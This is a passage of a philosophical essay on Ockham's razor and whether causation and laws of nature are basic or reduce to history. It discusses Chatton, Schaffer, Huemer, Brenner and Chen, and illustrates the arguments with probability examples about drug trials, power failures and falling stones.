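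The miracle is hard to replace with something more ordinary. A hidden electric element could heat the water while a screen blocked the fire, but the element and the screen would be extra things, and Chatton's test requires that nothing be added. Modern philosophers who want a case of this kind use chance instead of God, as in the story of two wizards whose spells each have an even chance of turning a prince into a frog.

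The texts in Brower-Toland (2023), *Deflecting Ockham's Razor*, show that Ockham and Chatton agreed about a good deal, although Joseph Wey, who edited Ockham's text, wrote that Ockham "vehemently opposes" Chatton's rule (translated in the blog post *anti razor*, 2011). Ockham accepted that a statement cannot go from false to true unless something in the world changes. But he thought movement or the passage of time may be enough, without anything beginning or ceasing to exist. For example, a woman who crosses the room is now next to the window, though nothing new exists.

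Chatton's test allows for this by holding the arrangement and the time fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this begs the question, because once movement and time are excluded, only a new thing could change what is true. Ockham replied that what suffices can vary from case to case. A soul and its act of will are enough to make it true that the soul caused the act if they come to exist naturally. If they come to exist by a miracle, "a hundred things are not sufficient". On this view, the fire, the water and the heat are enough unless God intervenes. Ockham therefore rejected the central demand of the anti-razor, that whatever makes a statement true must guarantee its truth in every possible situation.

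Chatton replied by asking what must exist for it to be true that God is cooperating with the fire. If Ockham names something, he has made the extra posit after all. If he says instead that things can be enough to make a statement true even though it could be false with all of them present, he can no longer show that any statement requires a posit. Chatton's example was baptism. The Church taught that baptism makes a soul acceptable to God, and most theologians took this to require a new quality in the soul, which they called charity. Without Chatton's test, anyone could say that God and the soul are enough to make the soul acceptable, except when God does not accept it. Ockham wanted to keep charity as a real quality, and his razor allowed posits required by religious authority, but he could not explain why authority required this one.

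The same problem arises outside theology. If a list of things can suffice despite exceptions, someone could say that a pot, some water and some heat are enough to make "this fire heated that water" true, except when there is no fire. Some version of Chatton's demand therefore seems right. A modern reductionist can try to meet it by listing the whole of history and the laws of nature, rather than just the fire, the water and the heat. If God heated the water, his doing so would be part of history or a breach of the laws, so something on the list would be different in Chatton's miracle.

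Ockham also argued that Chatton's extra items would not help. God could create the fire, the wood, the heat, the active heating and the being-heated directly, and it would still be false that the fire heated the wood. Chatton would then need another item to connect these, and so on without end. Chatton denied that God could do this, because a fire cannot have an active heating in it without heating something, just as a surface cannot have whiteness in it without being white. Keele compares this to an election, since God could make Smith president without the voters but could not make Smith the *elected* president that way.

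Keele thinks Chatton wins this exchange, but he notes that the anti-razor does not specify what sort of thing to add. Chatton posited an item whose whole nature is to make the causal statement true, and any such item would satisfy his test. Similarly, even if Cora showed that the pattern and the law do not suffice for causation, she would still have to explain why the missing item is a relation between dose and recovery rather than a power in the drug.

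### Facts the smaller theory cannot state

In modern terms, Cora could look for a fact that Ben's theory cannot express, a possible difference it cannot represent, or an observation it cannot explain, though these would not all show the same thing.

One argument is that nobody can describe history without mentioning causes. Donald Davidson once proposed that events differ only if they differ in their causes or effects. If there is no other way to tell events apart, Ada cannot say how many events her pattern contains until she knows what caused what. Schaffer agrees that this would refute reductionism, but he thinks an event's location and intrinsic nature are enough to distinguish it from others. He also gives a counterexample to the causal criterion, in which one event causes a green flash in one place and a loud boom in another, and the flash and the boom together cause a third event. The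 flash and the boom have the same causes and effects, but they are plainly two events.

Defenders of the causal criterion usually say that we know events only by their effects, so we should not posit intrinsic natures behind them. Schaffer replies that we also know those effects only by their effects on us. Anyone who followed this reasoning consistently would believe only in the contents of their own mind.

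Cora could also say that "the dose caused the recovery" is a fact Ben cannot state, because nobody has managed to define "cause" without using causal words. Schaffer doubts that anyone will, but he denies that reduction requires a definition, because reduction is about which things in the world depend on which. He imagines an endless movie whose frames follow no pattern. Nobody could finish explaining how the movie arises from its frames, but it still consists only of those frames.

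Tooley's contrary premise was that causal facts can supervene on non-causal ones only if a non-causal analysis is possible in principle. Schaffer remarks that Tooley gives no further argument for it. Whether the premise is plausible depends on what "in principle" allows. Imagine a world with only two patients, who both take the dose and then either recover or do not. There are four possible histories:

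- both recover
- only the first recovers
- only the second recovers
- neither recovers

If causal facts supervene on history, each of these histories determines whether the first patient's dose caused a recovery. Suppose the dose caused a recovery in the first two histories and not in the others. We can then define "the first patient's dose caused a recovery" as "both recovered, or only the first did", which contains no causal word. The same method works for a universe like ours, except that the list of histories would be infinitely long and each item would be a complete description of a universe.

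If Tooley counts such a list as an analysis, his premise is true, but then philosophers' failure to find a short definition is no evidence that there is no long one. If he means a definition that somebody could write down, their failure is good evidence that there isn't one, but the premise is no longer obvious and he has not defended it. Neither reading lets Cora infer a basic relation from the failed definitions.

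The failures do matter, because if the reductionist cannot define "caused" but wants her theory to include the sentence "the dose caused the recovery", then "caused" is one of her undefined terms. She adds no undefined concept only if we count just the concepts needed to describe what is fundamental. So if Ben could not state some fact without the word "cause", that would show that he needs a larger ideology, in Quine's sense, but not yet that the world contains a basic relation of causing.

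### Differences the smaller theory cannot represent

Cora would have a stronger result if she found two possible worlds with the same history and laws but different causes. Reductionism implies that no such pair exists, so finding one would refute Ben's theory however simple it is. Chatton would also have needed such a pair to refute someone whose list includes the whole of history and the laws.

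Ben can use the same method against anyone who wants to reduce his laws to history. Schaffer describes a world with a single electron, moving in a straight line forever. Newton's laws of motion might hold there, or the only law might be that everything moves in a straight line, or there might be two laws, that electrons move in straight lines and that protons move in circles with a radius of a mile. The history is the same in all three cases, so someone who thinks that history fixes the laws has to deny that these are three different possibilities.

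Schaffer thinks there is one possibility, which we can describe in three ways. Being able to imagine a situation does not prove that it is possible. For example, people can imagine trisecting any angle with a ruler and compass, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Schaffer also suggests why the three descriptions seem to describe different worlds. Seventeenth-century philosophers thought of laws as God's decrees, and it is easy to imagine God issuing different decrees for the same electron. People who no longer believe in the decrees may have kept the intuition.

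This shows how someone could have the intuition even if it were mistaken, but not that it is mistaken, and Ben may have a better reason for it. Physicists treat even an empty universe as possible under Newton's laws and under other systems of laws. Schaffer replies that a model can be useful without describing a real possibility. A geologist might learn something from a model in which water is H₂SO₄, though water could not have been anything but H₂O. That is fair, but the geologist has independent evidence of what water is, while Ben and the reductionist disagree about whether an empty universe could have different laws.

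If it is really possible for two cases to share the same history and laws but differ in their causal facts, then a theory with only history and laws leaves something out, though the pair would not show what. The absence of any such pair would not prove reductionism, because the reductionist also has to claim that history and the laws explain the causal facts. Similarly, a polygon always has as many angles as sides, but this does not tell us that either number depends on the other.

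### Observations the smaller theory cannot explain

Physicists posited the neutrino because a nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away. Cora can cite no such discrepancy, because she and Ben expect the same recoveries. She might say instead that we can see causation. When a boulder flattens a hut, or a man lifts a suitcase onto a rack, we naturally say that we see one thing making another happen.

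Schaffer takes no stand on whether this is right, but he thinks we could know basic causal relations, either by seeing them or inferring them from what we see. He therefore rejects a well-known argument for his own side, that causation must reduce to regularities because regularities are all we observe. By the same reasoning, he says, someone who thought we directly observe only our own sensations would have to give up belief in the external world.

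However, seeing a boulder flatten a hut does not show that causation is basic, just as seeing a movie does not show that it is more than its frames. To support Cora's view, an observation would have to be more probable if causation is basic than if it consists in history and laws. Such an observation would be ordinary scientific evidence for the causal relation she posits, and the razor would no longer be an objection to positing it.

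We can also ask whether the sciences need causation to explain observations. Schaffer thinks this question leads to the best argument for reducing causation. The equations of advanced physics describe how the world develops over time, and causes do not appear in them. Bertrand Russell said of bodies that attract one another by gravity that "there is merely a formula". Schaffer argues that if our best attempt at a systematic understanding of the world can do without a notion, that is strong evidence that the notion does not stand for anything basic.

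Medicine and economics often refer to causes. Schaffer replies that if causation were basic and only these sciences needed it, physicists could in principle answer every question about the world except what causes what, and would have to consult economists about that. He considers this absurd.

A primitivist might answer that physics needs causation too. If a beacon rotates at the centre of an enormous dome, its spot of light can move around the wall faster than light travels. This does not violate relativity, because nobody can use the spot to send a signal along the wall, and sending a signal means causing something at the other end. Schaffer responds that the primitivist has no basis for assuming that the spot's movement is not a causal process, since a basic causal relation could hold anywhere. This response is too quick, because someone can hold a piece of red glass against one part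 of the wall and see that the spot is white again as soon as it moves on. A primitivist can treat that as evidence about where the basic relation holds.

Ben does better than Cora here, because physicists do write down laws. However, a notion that science cannot do without may be only what Schaffer calls an "irreplaceable conceptual shortcut", which is how he regards laws. The success of physics shows that we need to talk about laws, but Ben needs a further argument that they are basic.

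### The argument from method

Schaffer uses the razor itself in what he calls the argument from methodology. He begins with a strong version:

1. Sound principles of method support reducing causation to history and laws.
2. If sound principles of method support this, then causation must reduce to history and laws.
3. So causation must reduce to history and laws.

He has two principles in mind. The first is economy, for which he cites the razor. The second is "theoretical fathomability", which requires that a theory not contain things we cannot make sense of. He thinks a basic causal relation would violate the second because it would be an inexplicable necessary connection between separate events.

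Schaffer rejects this version because its second step is "clearly false". Other considerations can outweigh a principle of method, and the razor prohibits a posit only if we do not need it. He therefore weakens the second step to the claim that if sound principles of method support reducing causation, then causation must reduce *unless there are strong enough considerations on the other side*. He adds the same condition to the conclusion. He expects nobody to deny the weaker argument, and he says the dispute is really about whether such considerations exist.

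He finds no argument that makes a causal posit necessary. He treats the failure to define causation as a fact about our concepts, and he holds that the claim that only causes distinguish events rests on reasoning that would eliminate the external world. When people think they have found two worlds that differ only in their causes, he thinks they have mistaken different descriptions for different possibilities. He allows that this last argument may keep some intuitive appeal, but not enough to make the posit necessary in the razor's sense. He then argues in the same way that laws reduce to history.

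The weaker argument is less safe than Schaffer supposes, because someone could deny its first step. Reducing causation leaves fewer things to count only if the Laser is correct or causings are identical to parts of history, and a primitivist can dispute both. Schaffer admits that the principle of fathomability is more disputable than economy. Cora might say that nothing is more familiar than one thing making another happen, and that she finds it harder to understand how a pattern across all of space and time could make it true that this dose cured this patient.

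### Who has to prove what

In its hedged form, the argument is that we should side with the reductionist unless Cora can give a good reason to think causation doesn't reduce. This seems fair if we start from history and the laws, which Ben and Cora both accept, because Cora is the one who wants to add something. Ockham similarly started with the fire, the water and the heat, and asked why anyone needed more.

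But Ben and Cora also agree that the dose caused the recovery. Chatton started from statements like this. He took it as given that the fire heated the wood and asked whether a proposed list of things was enough to make that true. If we start there, Ben also has a burden of proof, because he claims that a shorter list is enough.

Schaffer does not try to say exactly how causation arises from history and the laws. He is drawn to David Lewis's idea that it has to do with what would have happened otherwise, but he offers this only as a rough guide. He thinks that is enough, because we can see that a movie consists of its frames without having a definition of "movie". The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because everyone already agrees that frames are enough to make a movie, while the dispute here is about whether history and the laws are enough to make causes.

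One can accept that simpler theories deserve the benefit of the doubt without believing that causation reduces, so the argument from method does not assume its conclusion. But it does assume that the simpler theory can account for the facts both sides accept. Ben can partly show this, as Ockham did, by pointing out that the water would have stayed cold without the fire. If this works for ordinary cases, it is reasonable to ask Cora for a case where it fails, and for a reason to think that no better account in terms of history and laws would succeed.

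Suppose Cora cannot find one. Schaffer concludes that causation does reduce, which means there is no basic relation of the kind she describes. Someone following the razor of silence would not draw that conclusion. To get from "we do not need it" to "it does not exist", Schaffer needs a reason to think that unnecessary posits are less likely to be real.

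## Why an unneeded posit should lower belief

In probability theory, leaving a claim out of a theory never makes the theory less probable. Brenner's *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics* gives this as an example of an appeal to simplicity that should not be very controversial. But it supplies only part of the reason Schaffer needs, because Schaffer wants to deny Cora's relation, not just leave it out.

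### Silence and denial in numbers

The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Writing P for probability:

- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- P(A and not B) = P(A) × (1 − P(B given A))

The two formulas show that denying B is safer than asserting it only when P(B given A) is below one half. When the law had a probability of 0.8 and Cora's relation had a probability of 0.75 given the law, the probability that both were present was 0.6, and the probability that the law is true and the relation is absent was 0.2. If the relation has a probability of only 0.05 given the law, those probabilities become 0.04 and 0.76. Probability theory allows either 0.75 or 0.05, so anyone who uses the razor of denial against Cora has to explain why the lower figure is right.

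Brenner holds that the probability of a claim about what is basic measures how confident someone should be in it. This is a reply to the objection that such claims are necessarily true or necessarily false, so their probability is 1 or 0 and adding a true one would not lower a theory's probability. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, but a person who doesn't know it should be more confident that it is even than that it is 3.

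Uriah Kriegel, a critic of appeals to simplicity in metaphysics, thinks scientists need only leave out unneeded entities, not deny that they exist. If they posit five entities when they could have posited thirty-one, he says, they do not thereby deny the other twenty-six. Brenner answers with the theory that all known life has a common ancestor. Biologists who accept it reject the hypothesis that life had two or more separate origins, rather than just leaving it out, and they do so largely because one ancestor is simpler. If they are right to reject it, the case for simplicity must rest on more than the safety of leaving a claim out.

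### Where a preference for simplicity might come from

In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) reviews four accounts of why scientists should prefer simpler theories and asks whether any of them also works in philosophy.

According to the empiricist account, scientists have discovered many truths, and the best explanation is that their methods, which include preferring simple theories, tend to lead to the truth. Huemer notes that this argument may be circular, since "the best explanation" may just mean the simplest one. Brenner finds a similar problem with any argument from the past success of simple theories. That record fits the pattern "simple theories succeed before 2050 and fail afterwards" as well as it fits "simple theories succeed", and he can find no way to rule out the first pattern without appealing to simplicity. Even if the empiricist argument works, it doesn't explain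 why simplicity is a sign of truth, so we can't use it to predict where else simplicity will be one.

The boundary asymmetry account depends on the fact that complexity has a minimum but no maximum. We can't posit fewer than zero planets, but we can always posit one more. Suppose we give every possible theory of some phenomenon a degree of complexity, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities that the truth lies at each degree must add up to 1, and infinitely many of them can do this only if they eventually shrink towards zero, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The probabilities needn't fall steadily. The third degree could be the most probable, although Huemer thinks we would then wonder what was special about it.

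The numerousness account drops the assumption that the truth is likely to be simple. Suppose there are two simple theories and ten complex ones, and the truth is equally likely to be in either group. Each simple theory then has a probability of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and each complex theory has a probability of 0.5/10 = 0.05. Even if the truth has a 0.8 probability of being complex, each simple theory has a probability of 0.2/2 = 0.1, and each complex one has 0.8/10 = 0.08. So a person can prefer each simple theory to each complex one while believing that the world is probably complex.

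### One planet or eighty-three

Huemer thinks the fourth account, the likelihood account, is the most promising. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and the French astronomer Leverrier explained this by positing another planet, Neptune. He could adjust at least two things to fit the observations, the new planet's mass and its orbit. If he had posited 83 planets, he would have had 166 things to adjust and could have fitted a far wider range of wobbles in Uranus's path. His theory's fit with the wobble astronomers actually saw would then have been much less impressive.

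In an example from Huemer, one theory allows two observations, E1 and E2, which are equally probable. A more flexible theory allows four, E1 to E4, also equally probable. Then E1 occurs. Its probability was 1/2 on the first theory and 1/4 on the second, so the observation favors the first theory by two to one. If the theories were equally probable beforehand, their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. The first theory was riskier, because E3 or E4 would have refuted it.

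The same reasoning works for causes. You are at home when your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. Either the power failed, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. To put numbers on Huemer's case, suppose that both devices went off between eight and nine o'clock and that every minute was equally likely:

- **Power failure:** the devices go off together, in any one of 60 minutes, so the probability that both go off at 8:17 is 1/60.
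- **Two separate faults:** each device has its own minute, which makes 60 × 60 combinations, so the probability that both go off at 8:17 is 1/3,600.

The evidence favors the single cause by sixty to one. But suppose you left both devices on, went to Hawaii for six months, and found them off when you came home. A power failure explains this only if it is still going on when you walk in. If there was one hour-long failure at some point in the 180 days, the probability that it is happening at that moment is 1 in 4,320. A burned-out bulb and a crashed computer would still be off no matter when they had failed, so two separate faults make the evidence practically certain. The single cause is as simple as before, but the evidence now strongly favors two causes. Huemer adds that nobody would feel any need to give the power failure extra weight for its simplicity.

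The models compared so far leave some values open, whereas a specific theory fills them in. For example, "y is some straight-line function of x" is a model, while "y = 7 − 2x" and the parabola "y = 7 − 2x + x²" are specific theories. If both specific theories fit the data closely, both have a likelihood near 1, so likelihood gives the simpler one little or no advantage. Huemer argues that its advantage now comes from its prior. If each adjustable number could take ten values, there are 10² = 100 straight lines and 10³ = 1,000 parabolas. When the two models have equal priors, each line starts out ten times as probable as each parabola.

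Adding entities to a model does not always loosen its predictions. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two properties that scientists call parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables, and parsimonious by constraints if few patterns of data would fit it. Only parsimony by constraints matters to the likelihood account. The two properties often go together because most added parts are adjustable, but quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical parts and makes extremely precise predictions.

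Even the number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to how well a model will predict. Dubova and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers generated data from a cubic curve and fitted polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to them. The straight line predicted badly because it was too rigid, and the polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly because it followed the noise in the data. The cubic and the polynomial of degree 1,000 both predicted well. The largest model may have done so because common fitting methods steer it towards smooth curves, a constraint that the number of parameters doesn't reflect.

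Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony helps scientists who build models when the simplifying assumptions are right, but is not a universal guide. For example, most new drugs may have no effect, so "no effect" is a sensible starting assumption for an untested drug, but starting with the assumption that aspirin has no side effects would be a mistake. They also describe researchers who fit a complex model first and then use it to find a simple one. Some recent scientific successes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, came from extremely complex models, which weakens the empiricist account. It does less harm to the likelihood account, which never implied that a model with fewer parts must be better.

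### When both theories predict the same data

Cora's theory has one more component than Ben's, so the question is whether it also has fewer constraints. Suppose a version of her theory in which the causal relation isn't constrained by the law. In a ward of four patients, any number of recoveries from zero to four would then have a probability of 1/5. Three patients recover. Ben's law gave that result a probability of 0.42, and this version of Cora's theory gave it 0.2, so the evidence favors Ben's theory by about two to one, and the razor genuinely applies to the causal posit.

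Cora's actual theory includes Ben's law, so the ratio of the two theories' likelihoods is 0.42/0.42 = 1, however many patients the doctors treat. The likelihood account therefore can't give a reason to prefer Ben's theory.

Huemer finds the same thing in a dispute about the mind. Dualists believe that mental states do not reduce to physical states, and physicalists believe that they do, or at least that they supervene on them. The main evidence is the correlation between certain mental states and certain brain events. Dualists can fit any such correlation by positing a suitable law that connects mind and brain. This does not put them at a disadvantage, because physicalists can also fit any correlation by adjusting their view of which physical states the mental ones depend on. Similarly, Cora can adjust her view of where the causal relation holds, and a reductionist can adjust her view of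 which patterns count as causing.

Huemer thinks the other three accounts do no better. Philosophers can't point to a record of success like that of the natural sciences. The boundary account needs an endless series of theories, each positing more of the same, but dualism and physicalism are just two of four main answers to how mind and body are related. For the numerousness account, three of those answers (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism) recognize one basic kind of state and only dualism recognizes two, so the simpler group is the larger one. However, Huemer thinks any such grouping is too arbitrary to support a conclusion.

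Causation fits this pattern fairly well. Reductionists have proposed many definitions of "cause", and primitivists can disagree about what the basic relation connects and when it holds, so it is unclear which side has more theories to divide its probability among. The boundary account looks more promising, because one can imagine worlds with no basic causal relations, one, two, and so on without end. But that account only requires the probabilities to shrink eventually, so it would count against positing a very large number of basic causal relations while leaving open whether having none is more probable than having one.

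Huemer also considers the dispute over whether properties such as redness exist in addition to red things, and again finds that none of the four accounts favors the more economical side. He concludes that many philosophers' preference for sparse theories is "more aesthetic than epistemic in motivation". He admits that this doesn't strictly follow from two cases and four accounts, since someone might find a fifth account, or a philosophical dispute to which one of the four applies. But he thinks that philosophers who appeal to simplicity now need to explain why it is a virtue in science in a way that also covers their own arguments.

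He agrees with Sober's 1981 point that reducing one thing to another is not in itself a use of the razor, because the reductionist does not deny the existence of anything her opponent accepts. Ben, for example, accepts that the dose caused the recovery and denies only that this causal relation is basic.

Sober accepts some appeals to simplicity in philosophy and rejects others. He thinks a sound one rests on assumptions about the particular case rather than on a general principle. In the lamp and computer example, we prefer one cause in the first story and two in the second because of what we know about how long power failures last and how often bulbs burn out. M. B. Willard, who also criticizes appeals to simplicity in metaphysics, borrows Sober's example of a white crow, which counts against "all ravens are black" only for someone who already believes that crows and ravens are biologically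 related.

Brenner objects that such background beliefs often depend on simplicity themselves. He thinks biologists explain the shared traits of two species by common descent rather than by the intervention of extraterrestrials partly because common descent is simpler. He may be right, but Sober's view creates a further problem for anyone who wants to use the razor against Cora. The pharmacist could assign a prior to "drug" because she knew that ten of her hundred vials held the drug, but nobody has a sample of worlds with laws that shows how many also contained a basic causal relation.

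### Whether science and metaphysics are on a par

Brenner replies to Huemer that the four accounts fail in science too. He thinks there are no good arguments that simpler scientific theories are more likely to be true, except where one theory merely adds claims to another. Yet most people believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and Brenner suspects that without this belief we could not justify trusting induction or believing in other minds. He says that if we accept it in science without an argument, it is arbitrary to reject it in metaphysics unless we can point to a relevant difference. He cites Bradley's *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories* (2018) as another reply to critics of simplicity in metaphysics.

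Amie Thomasson points out that scientists turn to simplicity only after experiments have narrowed the field of theories, which experiments seldom do in metaphysics. Brenner doubts that this difference matters, because any finite set of data leaves infinitely many possible theories standing. If simplicity couldn't help us choose among theories before a test, he doesn't see why it would help afterwards.

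The likelihood account, if correct, gives a better reason to treat Ben and Cora differently from the lamp and the computer. It explains why one should blame the power failure, but it implies that simplicity doesn't help when theories make the same predictions. Brenner (2023) argues against this account in a later paper, *Theoretical virtues and the methodological analogy between science and metaphysics*. For any set of evidence, some wildly complicated theory entails exactly that evidence. That theory has a likelihood of 1, yet we still reject it. Brenner concludes that simplicity must raise a theory's prior probability.

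Huemer's point about specific theories partly answers this. A theory with a thousand settings, all fixed to yield our evidence, is one of an enormous number of theories with different settings, and each can have only a tiny share of the probability. Its prior is therefore low, and we needn't assume that complexity is bad in itself. This argument doesn't count against Cora's theory, since she has no obvious settings to fix that a reductionist does not have in some other form.

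In *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, Otávio Bueno and Scott Shalkowski (2020) attack the assumption that Brenner took for granted, arguing that simplicity is not a sign of truth even in science. Simple theories are easier to work with, which is a reason to use them but not to believe them. Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy agreed with the best physics of its day, while Copernicus had no physics of a moving earth and still needed epicycles (small circles whose centers move along larger ones). Anyone choosing between them by simplicity and unity would have chosen Ptolemy. Newton's theory of gravity had every theoretical virtue but turned out to be false, and Gottlob Frege's elegant reduction of arithmetic to logic proved inconsistent.

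Brenner replies that nobody takes simplicity to guarantee truth. Newton's theory could have deserved a high prior and still become less probable than Einstein's when new evidence came in. He also thinks that scientists relied on simplicity when they gave up Newton's theory. In 1919, Arthur Eddington reported that starlight bends around the sun as Einstein had predicted. A follower of Newton could have said that gremlins had tampered with Eddington's instruments to produce that result. This hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly, and Brenner believes we dismiss it because it is needlessly complex.

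His answer about Newton is convincing, but his gremlin example shows less than he thinks. "Gremlins tampered with the instruments" is a model that allows almost any reading. If it allows a hundred equally probable readings, its likelihood given the reading Einstein predicted is only 1/100. Specifying that the gremlins wanted that reading raises the likelihood to 1 but lowers the prior by the same factor. The likelihood account can therefore explain why we dismiss the gremlins, but it does not support a general rule against extra posits.

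On Brenner's reading, Bueno and Shalkowski also object that we cannot tell whether a posit is necessary until we know whether the theory containing it is true. He replies with a definition of "without necessity" that avoids this circularity. We should not lower a theory's prior by complicating it unless we gain at least as much elsewhere, for example in likelihood. If a posit cuts the prior to a quarter, it has to make the evidence more than four times as probable. The neutrino passed this test easily, because without it the missing energy was unexplained. Cora's relation does not make the recoveries any more probable than Ben's law does, so the trial results can't make up for any prior probability her theory loses by including it.

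That makes the size of the penalty crucial, and Brenner offers no way to calculate it. He claims only that simplicity gives some reason to believe a metaphysical theory, not that it is usually enough to justify belief. Schaffer needs a much stronger claim. A small penalty might lower the probability of Cora's relation, given the law, from 0.75 to 0.7, and denying the relation would still be a mistake.

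### Simplicity as a guide to laws

The claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true also faces a logical problem. If a parabola's x² term can be zero, every straight line is a parabola, so "the points lie on a line" can never be more probable than "the points lie on a parabola". Chen (2023), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, calls this the problem of nested theories. Huemer had to stipulate that the x² term is not zero to avoid it.

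His own example comes from general relativity. Let GR be the claim that our spacetime is one of those Einstein's equation permits. Let GR+ be the claim that it is either one of those or one of a few random spacetimes that break the equation. GR+ is much harder to state, since no simple formula covers the additions. But if GR is true then GR+ is true as well, so GR+ is at least as probable. The view that simpler claims are always more probable, other things being equal, therefore contradicts the laws of probability.

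Chen's solution is to treat simplicity as a guide to what is a law, not to what is true. According to his principle of nomic simplicity, if one claim is simpler than another, it is more likely to be a law, other things being equal. A law has to be true, but a truth need not be a law, so the probabilities can be arranged consistently. With some invented figures:

- GR+ is a law: 0.01
- GR is a law: 0.60
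- GR is true: 0.70
- GR+ is true: 0.71

The simpler claim is far more likely to be a law even though it is slightly less likely to be true.

Chen doesn't derive this principle from anything deeper. He points out that statistical defenses of simplicity, such as the one Sober developed with Malcolm Forster, apply to theories with different predictions, and he needs a principle for theories that fit the same evidence. For example, Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, fits all our evidence about slow-moving bodies. So does a law that matches it until next year and then follows a long, arbitrary formula. Chen argues that nobody could learn from experience without favoring the first law, and that we should accept the principle because induction depends on it. He concedes that the principle is vague, since simplicity has many aspects and nobody has a single measure of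 them. John Roberts, a philosopher of science, has objected that even Immanuel Kant would not have accepted such a strong claim about the world in advance of experience.

Chen's most important conclusion for the dispute about primitives is that reductionists and primitivists about laws need this principle equally. Reductionists often claim an advantage because, if laws only summarize history, we can find them by observing history, while Ben's basic law is something further that no observation could reveal. Chen replies that nobody observes the whole of history. Ada's records cover only the patients treated so far, but on a reductionist view the law summarizes what happens to every patient who will ever take the drug. Her records fit "three in four recover" and "three in four recover until 2030, and one in four after that" equally well. Reductionists define a law as part of the best summary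 of history, and count simplicity as part of what makes a summary best, but this definition doesn't guarantee that history has a simple summary. They have to expect that it does, just as Ben has to expect the basic law to be simple, and neither expectation follows from their theories of what laws are.

Cora accepts the same law as Ben, so Chen's principle about which law to believe applies equally to both of them. The principle counts against her causal relation only if she needs a second law to connect the relation to history, since two laws are less simple than one. An example would be a law that the relation holds between a dose and any recovery that the dose made more likely. A reductionist must also explain which parts of history amount to causing, but can present this as an account of what causing is rather than as another law of nature. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used a similar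 argument against dualism, which he said required too many laws connecting mind and brain, though Huemer notes that he later changed his mind about the argument.

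## What basic laws and causes are said to explain

Cora's relation could not make up for a lower prior, because it did not make the recoveries any more probable. Ben's law might do better against a theory that has no basic laws. Dropped stones have always fallen, and many philosophers think this would be incredible luck if nothing made it happen.

### The coincidence argument

Some reductionists follow David Lewis in defining laws as the general truths in the best summary of history, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. These aims compete. "Things exist", an example from Chen and Sheldon Goldstein's *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021), is very simple but leaves out nearly everything, and a list of every event would be far too long. On this view, the laws depend on history, which itself "has no deeper metaphysical explanation" (Hildebrand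 2020).

The philosopher John Foster objected that bodies could have behaved in countless other ways on countless occasions, so the constancy of gravity would be "an astonishing coincidence if it were merely accidental". Filomeno quotes him in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?* and, adapting a comparison by Galen Strawson, likens such a coincidence to a screen of random dots happening to show the whole of *A Clockwork Orange*.

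Filomeno presents the argument using a simplified universe that has a fixed number of moments and is in one of two states at each. For example, suppose someone lets go of 100 stones, and each stone either falls or hovers. If all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences are equally likely, the probability that every stone falls is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If there is a basic law that released stones fall, the probability is 1. After seeing all 100 fall, even someone who had given this law a prior probability of one in a billion should favor it by more than a billion trillion to one.

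A regular sequence needs explaining because such sequences are rare and a simple rival hypothesis predicts one of them. Its low probability is not enough. If 53 stones had fallen and 47 had hovered in no particular order, that exact sequence would also have had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody would have been surprised. Filomeno supports the claim about rarity with a result about compression. We can write each sequence of stones as 100 binary digits. There are only 2⁸⁰ instructions of 80 digits, so instructions of that length can generate at most one in 2²⁰ (about a million) of the sequences.

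### Where the small number comes from

The sum depends on the assumption that, without a law, every sequence has the same prior probability. This assumption applies the principle of indifference, by which possibilities should be given equal probability when no evidence favors one over another. Filomeno identifies this assumption as the premise that critics usually reject.

The result depends on how we spread our probability. Suppose we spread it evenly over the *number* of stones that fall, from 0 to 100, instead of over the sequences. Only one sequence has 100 falls, so it now has a probability of 1/101. The evidence still favors the law, but only by 101 to 1, which would raise a prior of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

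Someone who denies that there are basic laws also has a good reason not to treat all sequences as equally likely, because if she did, she could never learn from experience. After 99 stones had fallen, the probability that the last would fall too would still be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ / 2⁻⁹⁹, or one half. If she instead starts by treating every possible number of falls as equally likely, that probability is 100/101. Reductionists expect stones to go on falling, so they do not have the priors attributed to them in the coincidence argument.

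Filomeno argues that reductionists should rationally assign equal probabilities to all possible histories of the world. He asks us to imagine judging these histories before any of them has happened, when we know the full range of possibilities and, according to the reductionist, no basic chances favor one over another. He adds that it would be cheating to appeal to what we have seen since, because it is trivial that the world is probably orderly given that it is orderly.

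His premises do not force this conclusion, because a person can think that nothing explains why one history happened without being equally confident in all possible histories. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (Linford, 2025) reports a related point from the philosopher Barry Loewer. Reductionists hold that what happens in one place never *necessitates* what happens in another, but they can still treat one event as strong evidence about the other. Loewer also doubts that there is any privileged way to measure the whole space of possible histories. A theory of how gases behave supplies a measure that lets physicists say some states of a gas are rare, but no theory supplies one for histories.

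### Which law, and why that one

Another reply is that a basic law explains the falling stones only if we specify it as a law that makes stones fall. Hildebrand points out in *Laws of Nature* that the patterns in a video game have an obvious explanation, since a program imposes them. But a program can also fill a screen with random dots, so knowing only that there is some program gives us no reason to expect a pattern.

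The same is true of the claim that there is some basic law. Suppose a basic law fixes what each of the 100 stones will do. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such laws, one for each possible sequence. If they are equally likely, the probability that every stone falls is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as without a law. Linford reports that Loewer also replies that for every disorderly history the reductionist allows, the primitivist has to allow a set of basic laws that would produce it.

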